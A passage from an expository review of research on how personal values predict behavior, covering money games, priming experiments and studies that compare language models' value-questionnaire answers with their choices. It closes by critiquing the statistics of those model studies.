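
Half of the effect has disappeared, and so has half of the effect of power. Each value alone explains only about 2% of the variance in offers, but together they explain 9%. If the two values were perfect opposites, both correlations would be zero. Researchers who look at one value at a time could then conclude that values are unrelated to the offers, even though values influence many of them.

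Mixed motives, as in Cieciuch's lending example, may also help explain the weak link found in 2003 between benevolence and everyday helping. If ambitious people help about as often as kind people, neither ambition nor kindness will predict who helps. Unlike the social pressure explanation, this one implies that benevolence should predict helping best when the person helped can never return the favor.

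In one experiment in *The added value of perceived values*, players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when they learned that their partner prioritized self-transcendence. A selfish player would earn more by exploiting such a partner, so these players probably wanted to repay the cooperation they expected. People's beliefs about others can therefore change their behavior even when their own values stay the same. This weakens the correlation between values and behavior when people's beliefs about their partners differ.

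People's values may also affect what they think a game is about. Sagiv, Sverdlik and Schwarz (2011), in *To compete or to cooperate?*, designed two games around contributions to charity in which the best choice depended on what the player cared about. Contributing is rational for a player who is glad when others gain, since he can count their gain as part of his own payoff, while keeping the money is just as rational for a player who wants to come out ahead.

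The researchers presented their Paired Charity Game as a matter of cooperation. People contributed more if they valued universalism and benevolence, and less if they valued power, achievement and hedonism. Values were also linked to choices in the Group Charity Game, which the researchers presented as a competition. In that game, people contributed more if they valued benevolence over power.

Sagiv and colleagues also report that values predicted contributions in the paired game but personality traits did not. The finding about traits doesn't seem to hold for money games in general. Thielmann and colleagues pooled 770 studies of personality and behavior in games and found average correlations between −0.18 and 0.26 for 51 traits. Most of the traits with an obvious connection to the games had significant correlations.

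### How strong the link with generosity is

In *On the Validity of Probabilistic (and Cost-Saving) Incentives in Dictator Games*, Walkowitz (2018) had students in Cologne divide €10 with an anonymous partner. In the standard version, they gave away €1.69 on average, and nearly half gave nothing. The amount given correlated at 0.42 with self-transcendence and at −0.33 with self-enhancement.

Each version of the game had only 32 deciders, so these figures are imprecise. The students also completed the values questionnaire after the game. Giving half their money to a stranger may have led some to rate caring for others more highly, and keeping it all may have led others to rate success more highly. Either effect would inflate the correlation, even though the researcher recorded the behavior himself.

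Walkowitz also tried five cheaper ways to run the game, such as paying only half of the pairs or leaving people unsure until afterward whether they would be the giver or the receiver. Across the six versions, the correlation between self-transcendence and giving ranged from −0.10 to 0.42. He concludes that some of the cheaper versions distort the relation between generosity and other measures of concern for others. He may be right, but with 32 people per version, chance alone would produce this much variation in the correlations with self-transcendence more than one time in five. Averaged across all six versions, the correlation with giving is about 0.22 for self-transcendence and about −0.10 for self-enhancement.

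A score based on people's choices between several ways of dividing money predicted their gifts much better, correlating at 0.67 with giving in the standard game. The two tasks are nearly the same, so a strong correlation is expected, but it shows that the students' generosity was consistent enough for a good measure to predict it. Thielmann and colleagues cite similar evidence that when people play the same game twice, their choices correlate at around 0.70 to 0.80.

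In larger samples, value questionnaires do distinguish people who make generous choices from those who don't. Nezlek (2024) compared 1,655 students on a task of this kind. Students who preferred outcomes that were good for both sides rated benevolence, universalism and conformity higher, while those who put their own advantage first rated hedonism, achievement and power higher. The conformity result suggests that some people share because they think it is expected of them, so even an anonymous game may not measure only kindness.

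### Pooled studies of helping and harming

Money games and cheating tasks cover only a small part of how people treat each other. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, Euh and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range, including prosocial outcomes such as volunteering and helping and antisocial ones such as theft and violence. It uses four datasets with 176,216 people from 78 countries.

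They did not treat helping and harming as opposites, because the two are only weakly related and sometimes occur together. Extreme political activism, for example, can benefit one group while hurting another. A trait such as low inhibition can also encourage both, since it may make people quicker to help or hit a stranger.

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues compared self-focused and other-focused orientations. In Schwartz's theory, the self-focused values are self-enhancement and openness to change, and the other-focused values are self-transcendence and conservation. They also included personality traits, motives and other similar measures. Other-focused people generally helped more and harmed less, or approved more of helping and less of harming, and this pattern was highly consistent across countries and measures. Self-focused people tended to score higher on both helping and harming, but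 the link with helping varied a lot between countries. Overall, other-focused orientations had larger effects.

The positive link between self-focus and helping seems to contradict the money games, where people who valued power and achievement gave less. Part of the difference may be statistical. Centered scores for self-focused and other-focused values can't both correlate positively with helping, but uncentered ratings can, because an energetic person may care a lot about both success and other people and also do more of everything, including helping.

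*Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, a meta-analysis, also found that the values behind helping and harming partly overlap. It aims to explain what motivates a behavior by looking at which values go with it, rather than to predict who will do it. Weak correlations can be enough to show, for example, that harming others has more to do with wanting power than with wanting excitement, even if they are of little use in identifying the people who will do harm.

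The pooled figures on helping and harming also combine behavior with attitudes. They are good evidence for the direction of the links, but we still depend on the small experiments to estimate how strong the links would be if researchers had recorded every act themselves.

Attitudes are a useful standard of comparison because expressing an opinion requires no sacrifice. Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?* summarizes a 2013 meta-analysis by Diana Boer and Ronald Fischer, which found that attitudes about care and fairness are linked to how people weigh concern for themselves against concern for others. Attitudes about authority and moral purity, including political and religious ones, are linked to how people weigh openness to change against conservation. Boer and Fischer also found that the strength of these links varies by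 country.

Opinions about dishonesty are related to both contrasts, but only weakly. The uncorrected correlations that Feldman and colleagues found were all between 0.13 and 0.21 in size. This suggests that hypocrisy can't be the main reason why values predict dishonesty poorly. If people merely failed to live up to their values, we would expect those values to be strongly linked to their opinions, since disapproving of tax fraud takes no courage or sacrifice. More likely, a broad goal only partly determines what someone thinks about a particular question, and three or four survey items measure opinions crudely.

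### Whether small links add up

Defenders of value research can reply that the direction of the links between values and behavior matters more than their size. In surveys from dozens of countries, people who value power and achievement are more tolerant of dishonesty, and people who value self-transcendence are less tolerant. Feldman and colleagues found no sign that culture changed these relations. Universalism predicted cooperation in samples from Europe, China and the Middle East. Such different methods would be unlikely to give consistent results if values had nothing to do with behavior.

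However, the agreement is stronger for opinions than for recorded acts. The workers who could gain two cents by cheating were all from India, and those who valued self-transcendence more did not cheat less.

Defenders can also point out that weak links become stronger when researchers add up many acts, as with the twelve environmental habits in the Cardiff study. The gain is smaller when the acts are more closely related. According to Thielmann and colleagues, people's choices in different games correlate at around 0.40. A value that correlates at 0.20 with each choice would then correlate at 0.27 with total generosity over four games, and at no more than 0.32 over any number of games.

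This argument is correct only if the value pushes all the acts in the same direction. Adding up value-ambivalent acts won't help much, since the opposing motives cancel out in each act. And many decisions that matter to other people are not repeated. Someone deciding whether to trust a business partner with a large sum cares about what the partner will do that one time.

Weak links between values and behavior also add up over many people. If the figures from the cheating task held for a firm with a thousand employees, about 90 of the 500 who valued self-enhancement most would cheat when they had the chance, compared with about 35 of the other 500. The firm would notice the difference in its losses. But it would be wrong to distrust any one employee in the first group because of their values, since more than four in five of that group would not cheat.

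### What recorded acts support

The following table lists the available correlations between values and recorded acts. For the money experiment that Schwartz described in 1996, it gives figures only for power and benevolence. The students in the fourth row took part in two pilot studies for the cheating task, in which they could also lie for money.

| Recorded act | People | Self-enhancement | Self-transcendence |
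|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative division of money, 1996 | 90 | −0.37 | 0.38 |
| Giving in the standard dictator game | 32 | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| Giving, average of six versions | 192 | −0.10 | 0.22 |
| Lying for money, pilot studies | 72 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Lying about living in the EU | 135 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The strongest correlations come from the smallest samples, as one would expect if chance had inflated some of them, so the larger samples are probably closer to the truth. They suggest a correlation of about 0.2 when the value fits the act well, as concern for others fits giving money away. At a correlation of 0.22, about 57% of people above the median on self-transcendence would also be above the median on generosity, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

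Values don't do badly compared with personality traits. In the analysis by Thielmann and colleagues, the highest average correlation between any of the 51 traits and behavior in games was 0.26. Single acts are hard to predict from any general description of a person. Watching someone make a similar choice works far better, with a correlation of 0.67 in the dictator game, but it may be little help in predicting what they do in other situations. In Cardiff, for example, how people divided points didn't predict their everyday helping.

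## Experiments that bring a value to mind, and what people think a value requires

Even a long-held value can affect an act only if it comes to mind and the person sees the act as serving it. A man who cares about nature may buy a wasteful television because he is thinking only about picture quality, or because he doesn't believe one television makes any difference to nature. Surveys seldom measure either step, but experimenters can vary both.

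Sagiv and Roccas, in *How Do Values Affect Behavior?* (2021), group the ways values affect behavior under three principles. Accessibility concerns whether a value comes to mind, interpretation concerns what people think it requires of them, and control concerns how people keep their behavior in line with their values. *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values*, which draws on their model, notes that people may overlook even important values for a while when they are short of time, money or options.

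### Reminding people of a value

Psychologists often bring a concept to mind by priming. Participants encounter the concept in one task, such as a word puzzle, and then do a second task that seems unrelated. Researchers choose at random who encounters the concept, so a difference between the groups in the second task must come from the first task or from chance.

Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland used priming in some of the six studies in *Motivated decision-making* (2002). After a task that primed environmental values, participants chose more environmentally friendly products, such as a greener television, but only if those values were central to them, meaning part of how they saw themselves.

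Priming drew participants' attention to information about the environment and made them give it more weight. That can change a choice, as in the following invented example. Suppose television A scores 8 for its picture and 4 for saving energy, while television B scores 6 and 7. If a buyer gives the picture 70% of the weight, the totals are 6.8 for A and 6.3 for B, so he buys A. If a reminder of nature makes him weigh the two equally, the totals are 6.0 and 6.5, so he buys B. His ratings of both televisions are the same, and he may value nature no more in general than before.

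Someone who doesn't care about nature has no such motive to strengthen, so the reminder doesn't change his weights. Centrality matters for interpreting the result because a first task that merely suggested an answer should have worked on everyone. The result also fits the idea that a situation raises a value's momentary importance, or value state, mostly in people who already hold the value.

Verplanken and Holland also found that heightened self-focus led participants to donate in line with altruistic values if those values were central to them. Thinking about oneself apparently brings to mind whatever one's self-image contains, which for some people includes generosity. In *Different selves, different values* (2009), Verplanken, Trafimow and colleagues pursued this idea in three further experiments on how people's views of themselves affect the values they use.

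Acting against a value can have a similar effect. Participants who had done so in an unrelated setting then made choices that agreed with the value, perhaps to restore their view of themselves. This is an example of what Sagiv and Roccas call control. It weakens the correlation between values and single acts, because a person may neglect a value in the morning and make up for it in the afternoon.

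Verplanken and Holland also tested whether centrality was just a favorable attitude. They used their measure of centrality to predict voting and found that it was distinct from attitudes.

### Reminders that weaken the opposing value

If values conflict as the value circle implies, reminding people of one value should also make them less likely to act on the opposite one. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues tested this in five experiments on students at Cardiff University (*Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, 2009).

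The first experiment changed the students' priorities instead of just reminding them of a value. The students ranked sixteen values and then saw a made-up average of their fellow students' rankings. One group saw an average that put loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace first. When this group ranked sixteen new values, they placed self-transcendence values such as forgiveness and social justice about 2.3 places higher than they had placed such values in the first ranking, and self-enhancement values 2.6 places lower. Some values must fall in any ranking when others rise, but the fall was concentrated in the opposing values, as the theory predicts, rather than spread over all the others.

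The other experiments used priming. In the second, students unscrambled sentences that contained words for tradition, stimulation or furniture, then compared themselves with the average student. Compared with the furniture group, the tradition group was less inclined to deny their faults and the stimulation group was more inclined to deny them. The priming did not affect students' claims about their good qualities.

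The last three experiments recorded behavior. In the cleanliness experiment, students worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons, and the researchers noted how soon they asked for a new pen or reached for the wipes. In the curiosity experiment, students said which quiz answers they wanted to know more about. In the final experiment, students searched for hidden words for five minutes and could then volunteer up to two hours for unpaid research. The table shows the averages. The last two rows give standardized scores from the same students.

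| Behavior | Students | After the opposing value | Control group | After the matching value | Did the opposing value differ from control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness (1 to 4) | 58 | 2.30 | 2.84 | 3.21 | Not significantly (p = 0.08) |
| Curiosity (wanted answers per unknown answer) | 60 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.46 | Not significantly (p = 0.08) |
| Words found | 107 | −0.54 | −0.17 | 0.71 | Not significantly (p = 0.07) |
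| Time volunteered | 107 | −0.73 | −0.13 | 0.85 | Yes |

The matching value was security for cleanliness, self-direction for curiosity, achievement for word search, and benevolence for volunteering. Security and self-direction served as each other's opposites, as did achievement and benevolence.

All four rows show the predicted order. But the new claim was that a reminder reduces behavior tied to the opposing value, and that reduction was significant by the usual standard only for volunteering. Maio and colleagues defend a more lenient, one-tailed test for cleanliness and curiosity because they had predicted the direction. This is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if they had committed to the test before seeing the data.

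### How far to trust the priming results

The groups in the cleanliness experiment had about nineteen students each, so only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more would be statistically significant. The security reminder raised cleanliness by about 0.36 standard deviations over the control group. If that is the true effect, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five, and each significant estimate would be at least 80% too large. When journals mostly publish significant results, a literature of small experiments will contain many inflated effects.

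The final experiment has the opposite problem, because its effects are suspiciously large. Students who had memorized words such as "helpful" and "forgiving" volunteered about two standard deviations more time than those who had memorized words such as "ambitious" and "capable". That is roughly the difference in height between men and women. For two groups of equal size, a difference of d standard deviations corresponds to this correlation:

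r = d / √(d² + 4)

An effect of d = 2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between the list a student memorized and the time he volunteered. The values people have held for years correlate with recorded acts at about 0.2 in the larger samples. Imprecise questionnaires explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely that a few minutes with a word list matter so much more than a person's lasting priorities. Some students may have guessed what the researcher hoped to see. Maio and colleagues excluded five who seemed suspicious, but others may not have mentioned their suspicions.

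Other psychologists have since repeated well-known priming experiments from these years and often found no effect. The final experiment was based on a finding they failed to reproduce, that words such as "succeed" help people solve word puzzles.

The most interesting result of the 2002 studies, that priming works only when a value is central, is the one that most needs a large replication. To show that an effect exists in one half of a sample and not in the other, researchers need about four times as many people as they would to detect an effect of the same size in everyone.

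Later experiments with environmental values have had mixed results. The master's thesis *The Influence of Activating Environmental Values on Recycling Attitudes and Recycling Intentions* (Hendriks, 2020) cites a 2014 experiment by Hahnel and others in which people who had rated pictures of landscapes were willing to pay more for an electric car. Hendriks had 108 people in the Netherlands rate similar pictures, half before answering questions about recycling and half afterward. Rating the pictures first made no significant difference to recycling attitudes or intentions.

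This was a weak test. Attitudes averaged 6.2 out of 7 and intentions 5.8, so neither could rise much. Hendriks had also told everyone the study was about the environment and recycling, which may have reminded the control group of the same values. With 108 people, he had about a one-in-four chance of missing an effect as large as the one in the electric-car experiment.

Together, the priming experiments make it plausible that reminding people of a value can affect their choices, but their estimates of the effect's size are unreliable.

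### Different examples of the same value

People who have the same value in mind may still think of different acts. A value instantiation is a concrete act or situation that someone takes as an example of an abstract value. For one person, protecting the environment means sorting rubbish, and for another it means giving up short flights. They may score the same on a values questionnaire, but if a behavior checklist covers only rubbish, the second person will appear not to act on the value.

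In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for such examples. For four of 23 values, each participant described situations in which each value mattered, who was involved and what they did. The researchers expected answers to differ between countries, partly because living conditions do. For instance, they thought Brazilians might connect family security with protection from violence, since Brazil's homicide rate was 25 times the UK's.

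The examples people gave of a value showed few large differences between countries, mainly because people in the same country disagreed so much. In Brazil and the United Kingdom, only seven examples each came from at least half of the people asked about a value, and in India none did. More than half of the Brazilians asked about family security mentioned supporting their parents, but no example was as common in the United Kingdom.

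Only two examples differed by more than fifty percentage points between countries. Among participants, 62% of Brazilians and 3% of Indians gave putting rubbish in the bin as an example of protecting the environment, and 57% of the British and 6% of Indians gave art as an example of creativity. Language may explain part of both differences, because the Indian participants wrote in English and gave short answers that the researchers often struggled to interpret.

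In a second study, Brazilian and British students saw 138 examples and chose the value that each example promoted most. The Brazilians clearly matched 94 of the 138 to the intended value, and the British 110 of 137, after the researchers dropped one example in Britain. So people usually recognize examples they might not have thought of themselves. This is a problem for value research, because people may all accept an act as kind or environmentally friendly when a researcher lists it, but not think of it when they have to act.

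Brazilian and British participants disagreed more deeply about a few examples. 84% of the Brazilians linked "living your own life and not following the crowd" to self-discipline, while 83% of the British linked it to freedom. Schwartz places self-discipline under conformity and freedom under self-direction, on opposite sides of the circle. A researcher who used this act to measure self-direction in both countries could get a misleadingly weak correlation in Brazil.

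The example people think of can also affect what they do next. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people acted on a value more after thinking about a typical example of it than after thinking about an unusual one. In Britain, discrimination against left-handed people is an unusual example of an equality issue, even though people find it unacceptable.

### When people disagree about what an act serves

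Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, argue that a value can motivate an act only if the person believes the act serves it. If someone thinks electric cars harm the environment, caring about nature will make him dislike the cars. The value should correlate with the act in a group where most people share a belief about the act, but the correlation may vanish where they don't.

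The researchers tested the part of this argument that concerns individuals. They measured the values of 1,724 people, mostly Americans, with the PVQ-RR and then described three decisions to them. For each decision, they randomly gave each participant one of three descriptions: a neutral one, one that made the act seem to serve a particular value, or one that made it seem to harm that value.

In the first decision, the candidate for a computing job was an immigrant. In the favorable description he had also faced discrimination, and in the unfavorable one a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment. In the second, participants considered sharing a ride with a driver whose reviews either called him extremely careful or suggested he had been partying before the trip. The third decision was about a training course whose teacher either demanded complete trust and memorization or welcomed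 controversial topics.

The table shows how much the intention to act, on a seven-point scale, changed with each extra point on the value.

| Decision | Value | Seems to serve the value | Neutral | Seems to harm the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the immigrant | Universalism: concern | 0.52 | 0.32 | −0.39 |
| Share the ride | Security: personal | 0.03 (not significant) | −0.70 | −0.56 |
| Take the course | Conformity: rules | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.13 |

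People who cared more about justice for everyone were more willing to hire the applicant in one version and less willing in another. This shows how disagreement could hide the influence of a value. Suppose that a share p of a population sees the hiring as just, the rest see it as unjust, and these beliefs are unrelated to how much people value justice. The slope in the whole population is then:

0.52p − 0.39(1 − p)

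It is zero when p is about 0.43. In a survey of that population, valuing justice would appear unrelated to the decision, although it influences people on both sides.

Two people who value personal security equally may choose differently if they picture different dangers. Two travelers, for example, might both rate security two points above the average and be deciding whether to share a stranger's car at night or wait for a bus. One pictures a tired driver causing a crash, so she takes the bus. The other pictures a robbery at the empty bus stop, so she takes the car. The slopes for people's opinions of the ride, which were −0.28 with the reckless driver and +0.22 with the careful one, give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Two extra points of security would lower the first traveler's opinion of the car by 0.56 and raise the second's by 0.44, moving them a full point apart. A researcher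 who had classified the bus as the safe choice would conclude that the second traveler doesn't act on her values, but could have predicted her choice by asking what she was afraid of.

The experiment can't separate a changed interpretation from changed facts, because riding with a careful driver and riding with a reckless one are different acts. Ponizovskiy and colleagues reply, fairly, that people in real life also act on different information about the same thing, as when some newspapers describe migrants as victims of discrimination and others as a threat.

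Beliefs also don't explain all the results. Compared with the neutral description of the applicant, the favorable one didn't make hiring him seem more just, but it slightly strengthened the link with universalism. The mention of discrimination may have brought the value to mind, which would be an effect of accessibility, not interpretation. And the outcomes were intentions in imaginary situations, where acting on a value takes no effort.

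Measuring intentions may also overstate how well values predict behavior. According to *When values matter*, values predict people's intentions better for the distant future, while practical considerations matter more for the near future. Someone who values kindness may promise in March to help a friend move in June, but by late May she is thinking about her back and her deadlines. Answering a questionnaire about values in general is more like making the decision in March.

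### What the experiments add about cause

When a survey finds that people who value nature also buy efficient appliances, their upbringing may explain both, or buying the appliances may have taught them to value nature. Neither possibility can explain a difference between people randomly assigned to think about nature and people assigned to think about furniture. If the priming results are sound, they show that having a value in mind can change a choice.

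However, these experiments vary whether people think of a value, whereas surveys compare people who differ in how important it is to them. Verplanken and Holland come closest to connecting the two approaches, since the reminder worked only when the value was central. But they couldn't assign centrality at random. People who see environmental values as central may also know more about energy labels, which may make a reminder affect them more.

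The value-ranking experiment at Cardiff changed how important students considered certain values, at least for a few minutes, but Maio and colleagues didn't record any behavior afterward. They point out that other researchers have changed behavior with the same procedure, and that changes in values have lasted for more than six months. But the procedure works by making people dissatisfied with their own values, and the Cardiff researchers also told students what their peers admired. If behavior changes after such feedback, it may be because people want to fit in.

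In the experiment with three decisions, the same value raised intentions in one group and lowered them in another. A flattering self-image or a habit of choosing high numbers can't explain this difference, because either would affect all the groups alike. People seem to use their values to judge an act once they have formed a view of what it involves.

These studies don't establish how much of the ordinary correlation between values and behavior is causal. To find out, researchers would have to change how important a value is to randomly chosen people, without hinting at what is expected of them, and then record how those people behave months later.

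## Language models that answer a value questionnaire and then choose between actions

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing, and further training shapes how they respond to users. People now ask them for advice about jobs, money and family quarrels, where one suggestion may favor security and another independence. Researchers want to know which values a model tends to favor before people rely on its advice.

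A language model can fill in the PVQ-40, a value questionnaire, in seconds. If its ratings predicted its advice, developers could compare models without reading thousands of conversations. Some researchers also want models to imitate human respondents. For that purpose, *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) combines the PVQ-40 with the list of 85 everyday acts from the 2014 Russian study.

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) use "values" and "actions" as labels for two kinds of answers, which doesn't require assuming that a model has goals of its own. But the results for people don't automatically carry over to models. A person's ratings draw on years of wanting and doing things, whereas a model's ratings are text from the same training that shaped its advice. Researchers therefore have to test whether a model's two kinds of answers agree.

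### Three thousand dilemmas from Reddit

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared questionnaire answers with choices in both language models and people. They took 3,000 Reddit posts, 600 each on careers, money, education, relationships and ethics. For every post, the language models GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's ten value types. The researchers then arranged each post's twenty actions into five questions with four options each, making 15,000 questions in all.

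In one post, a separated mother complains that her son's father didn't consult her before planning to take the three-year-old to his new partner's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. She can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify their agreement, focus on how much the boy will enjoy himself, or remind the father of the family traditions they agreed to uphold. The first option presumably stands for power, the third for hedonism and the last for tradition. Two experts tried to match values to options in fifty such questions and were right 91.3% of the time.

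The ten models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick from American companies, and Qwen-2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5 from Chinese ones. Each completed the PVQ-40 and answered the questions, although the researchers gave Grok 4 only a tenth of them because it was slow and expensive. They also recruited 55 Americans, 47 of whom passed the attention checks. These participants completed the PVQ-40 and then answered a little over a hundred of the questions.

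Every model and person therefore had two profiles of ten numbers. One contained their centered PVQ scores, and the other showed how often they chose each value's options, minus the 10% expected from random choice.

The models' choice profiles were almost identical, with every pair correlating at 0.99 or 1.00, wherever the developers were based. Their questionnaire profiles were also similar, with self-direction, universalism and benevolence high and power, achievement and tradition low. Most pairs correlated above 0.85, but Gemini's correlations with the other models averaged 0.70. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

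But the questionnaire profiles correlated only weakly with the choice profiles, at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap" and conclude that questionnaires can't show which values guide a model's decisions.

### Comparing values or comparing people

These two correlations measure something different from the similar-looking ones in studies of human behavior, which compare people on a single value. Huang and colleagues compared the values within a profile to see whether options for higher-rated values were chosen more often.

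An invented example with three people and three values shows that the two methods can give completely different results. Each cell gives a person's centered rating of a value, followed by how often that person chose the value's options.

| Person | Benevolence | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +1.5, 35% | −0.2, 48% | −1.3, 17% |
| Ben | +1.0, 30% | 0.0, 50% | −1.0, 20% |
| Carla | +0.5, 25% | +0.2, 52% | −0.7, 23% |
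| Average | +1.0, 30% | 0.0, 50% | −1.0, 20% |

Across the three people, ratings of each value perfectly predict how often they choose it. Anna rates benevolence higher than the others do and chooses it most often, while Carla rates it lowest and chooses it least often. Ratings of security and power predict choices equally well. But the average ratings of benevolence, security and power (+1, 0 and −1) correlate at only 0.33 with the average choices (30%, 50% and 20%), because all three people choose security more than their ratings suggest, perhaps because the questions often involved danger.

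If everyone rates benevolence high and chooses it often, the profiles of ratings and choices will match well, even if the people who rate it highest choose it no more often than the rest. So we can't infer from a correlation of 0.32 or 0.41 over values whether a questionnaire would help someone choose between two people or two models.

The correlations are also very imprecise, because each rests on ten points. The usual method for finding a confidence interval first transforms the correlation:

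z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.32 and n = 10, z is 0.33 and its standard error is 0.38. Converted back to r, the 95% interval is about −0.4 to 0.8. For r = 0.41, it is about −0.3 to 0.8. The data therefore give no reason to think that people act on their stated values more than models do. Asking more questions wouldn't help much, since there would still be only ten values.

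The result for people also doesn't independently confirm the result for models. Huang and colleagues call 0.32 a mean correlation, but they take it from a matrix of correlations between average profiles. In that matrix, the average choices of models and people correlate at 0.99, and their average ratings at 0.91. Each headline figure is a correlation between average ratings and average choices, and because models and people are so similar on both, the two figures were bound to be close.

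A company choosing a model would find it more useful to know whether differences in ratings predict differences in choices. These ten models made nearly the same choices, so there was almost no variation to predict, which is an extreme case of range restriction. Someone could predict how one of them would answer the Reddit questions from any other model's answers, without using the questionnaire.

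### Why the models chose alike

The models may agree because similar training gave them similar priorities, as Huang and colleagues believe, or because some options were better advice than others. The instructions asked for the "most appropriate" or "best" action, and proposing a calm meeting is sensible advice for the separated mother whatever one's values. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 had to write an action for every value, even those that had little to do with the problem, so some options were probably heavy-handed or irrelevant.

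If so, the choice profile partly measures how easily each value turns into good advice. This would explain why people, who read the same kinds of options, had the same average profile as the models. It could also explain the weak correlation with the questionnaire. For instance, the models rated universalism highly, but concern for all people and for nature is little help in deciding whether to ask for a raise.

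The contrast with the varied human profiles is also exaggerated. Each value appeared in about 43 of a person's 107 scored questions. Someone who picked options at random would choose each value 10% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. For a model that answered all 15,000 questions at random, the standard deviation would be about 0.2 points. People also gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69.4% of the time. The 47 people form 1,081 pairs, while the ten models form 45, so extreme correlations are much more likely among the people. People probably differ more than these models, but a fair comparison would give each model the same 107 questions as one person.

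Huang and colleagues call the choices "enacted" values, but that term is too strong. People and models picked from a list of actions for a stranger's dilemma, and their choices had no consequences. This is closer to the imagined decisions in some of the human experiments than to recorded behavior. A chatbot's conduct consists largely of text, but even so, the replies it writes freely would be a closer test than its choices from a list.

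### Changing the wording or assigning a value

The questionnaire results depended more on the wording of the instructions than the choices did. Huang and colleagues used five versions of the instructions for each task and calculated the standard deviation of the scores across versions as a percentage of their average. It was 9.3% for the PVQ-40 and 2.5% for the choices. For a value with an average rating of 4 on the six-point scale, 9.3% is about 0.4 points.

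Part of the difference may come from the instructions. One version of the questionnaire asked about the model's "personality" or "inclinations", another told it to answer like an individual reflecting on its internal state, and a third asked for its default behavior, not "hypothetical ideals". These are arguably different questions, whereas the instructions for the choices were nearly interchangeable. The choice scores are also averages over thousands of questions, so the effect of wording on any one answer has little influence on the score.

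Still, *GYROval* (2026), which presents a test of cultural values in models, cites a similar pattern. The priorities revealed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices agreed more closely across five contexts than its stated priorities did (0.76 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). The gap was smaller for GPT-4o (0.69 against 0.63). Translation made little difference in the Reddit study, where each model's ratings on the English and Chinese versions of the PVQ-40 correlated at 0.95 or more.

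In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues gave four models a value and asked which option best reflected it. The models were right 88.7% of the time on average, about as often as the experts. The weak correlation between ratings and choices therefore probably doesn't arise because the models fail to recognize which value an option expresses.

The researchers then told the same models to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. Accuracy fell most for Gemini, by 3.9% on average and by 6.6% for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance" and see it as another gap between knowing and doing. But even an ambitious person wouldn't take the most ambitious option in every family quarrel, so some of the answers counted as errors may be realistic.

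They also report drops of up to 10% on the questions where a model had first recognized the value correctly. This is weak evidence of resistance, because selecting questions that a model got right guarantees some decline when it answers again. If a model is right 89% of the time in both tasks and its errors in the two tasks are independent, it will get 89% of the selected questions right the second time, a drop of 11 points without any resistance.

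Stronger instructions can completely change a model's priorities. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone whose decisions follow a "single supreme principle", using each of the ten values in turn. Each time, the chosen value ranked first in the models' advice, even hedonism, which GPT-5.2 had ranked last without the instruction. So a questionnaire given without instructions may be of little use for judging a model that a company has told to play a particular role.

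### Agreeing with a value and choosing an act

Shen and colleagues avoided one weakness of the Reddit study by pairing each statement of a value with two acts written for that value. They combined the 56 values from Schwartz's survey with twelve countries and eleven topics, such as work, religion and health, to make 7,392 cases. In each case, they told a model to imagine it came from that country and asked whether it agreed with the value. Separately, they had it choose between an act that supported the value and one that went against it. They used eight versions of each prompt and averaged the answers.

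The actions did not always clearly express the values they were paired with. In one case about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a contradiction and a possible threat to people's autonomy. But someone who dislikes domination could easily describe a manager's ordinary duties in the same terms.

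They measure agreement between the two tasks with the F1 score, which depends mainly on the values that a model rejects:

F1 = 2b / (2b + m)

Here b is the number of cases in which the model rejects the value and chooses the opposing act, and m is the number of mismatches. Cases in which it supports the value both times don't count, though they are the large majority. The table shows the number of mismatches of each kind and the range of F1 scores across countries.

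| Model | Mismatches | Agreed, then chose the opposing act | Rejected, then chose the supporting act | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 626 | 427 | 0.40 (Philippines) | 0.54 (Canada) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 802 | 284 | 0.30 (Uganda) | 0.52 (France) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 903 | 203 | 0.31 (Philippines) | 0.50 (Germany, France) |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5% | 415 | 729 | 0.47 (Philippines) | 0.67 (United States) |
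| Gemma 2 9B | 16.1% | 497 | 695 | 0.37 (Philippines) | 0.52 (Australia) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 16.3% | 789 | 413 | 0.41 (India) | 0.59 (United States) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.2% | 36 | 1,385 | 0.14 (Nigeria) | 0.21 (Uganda) |

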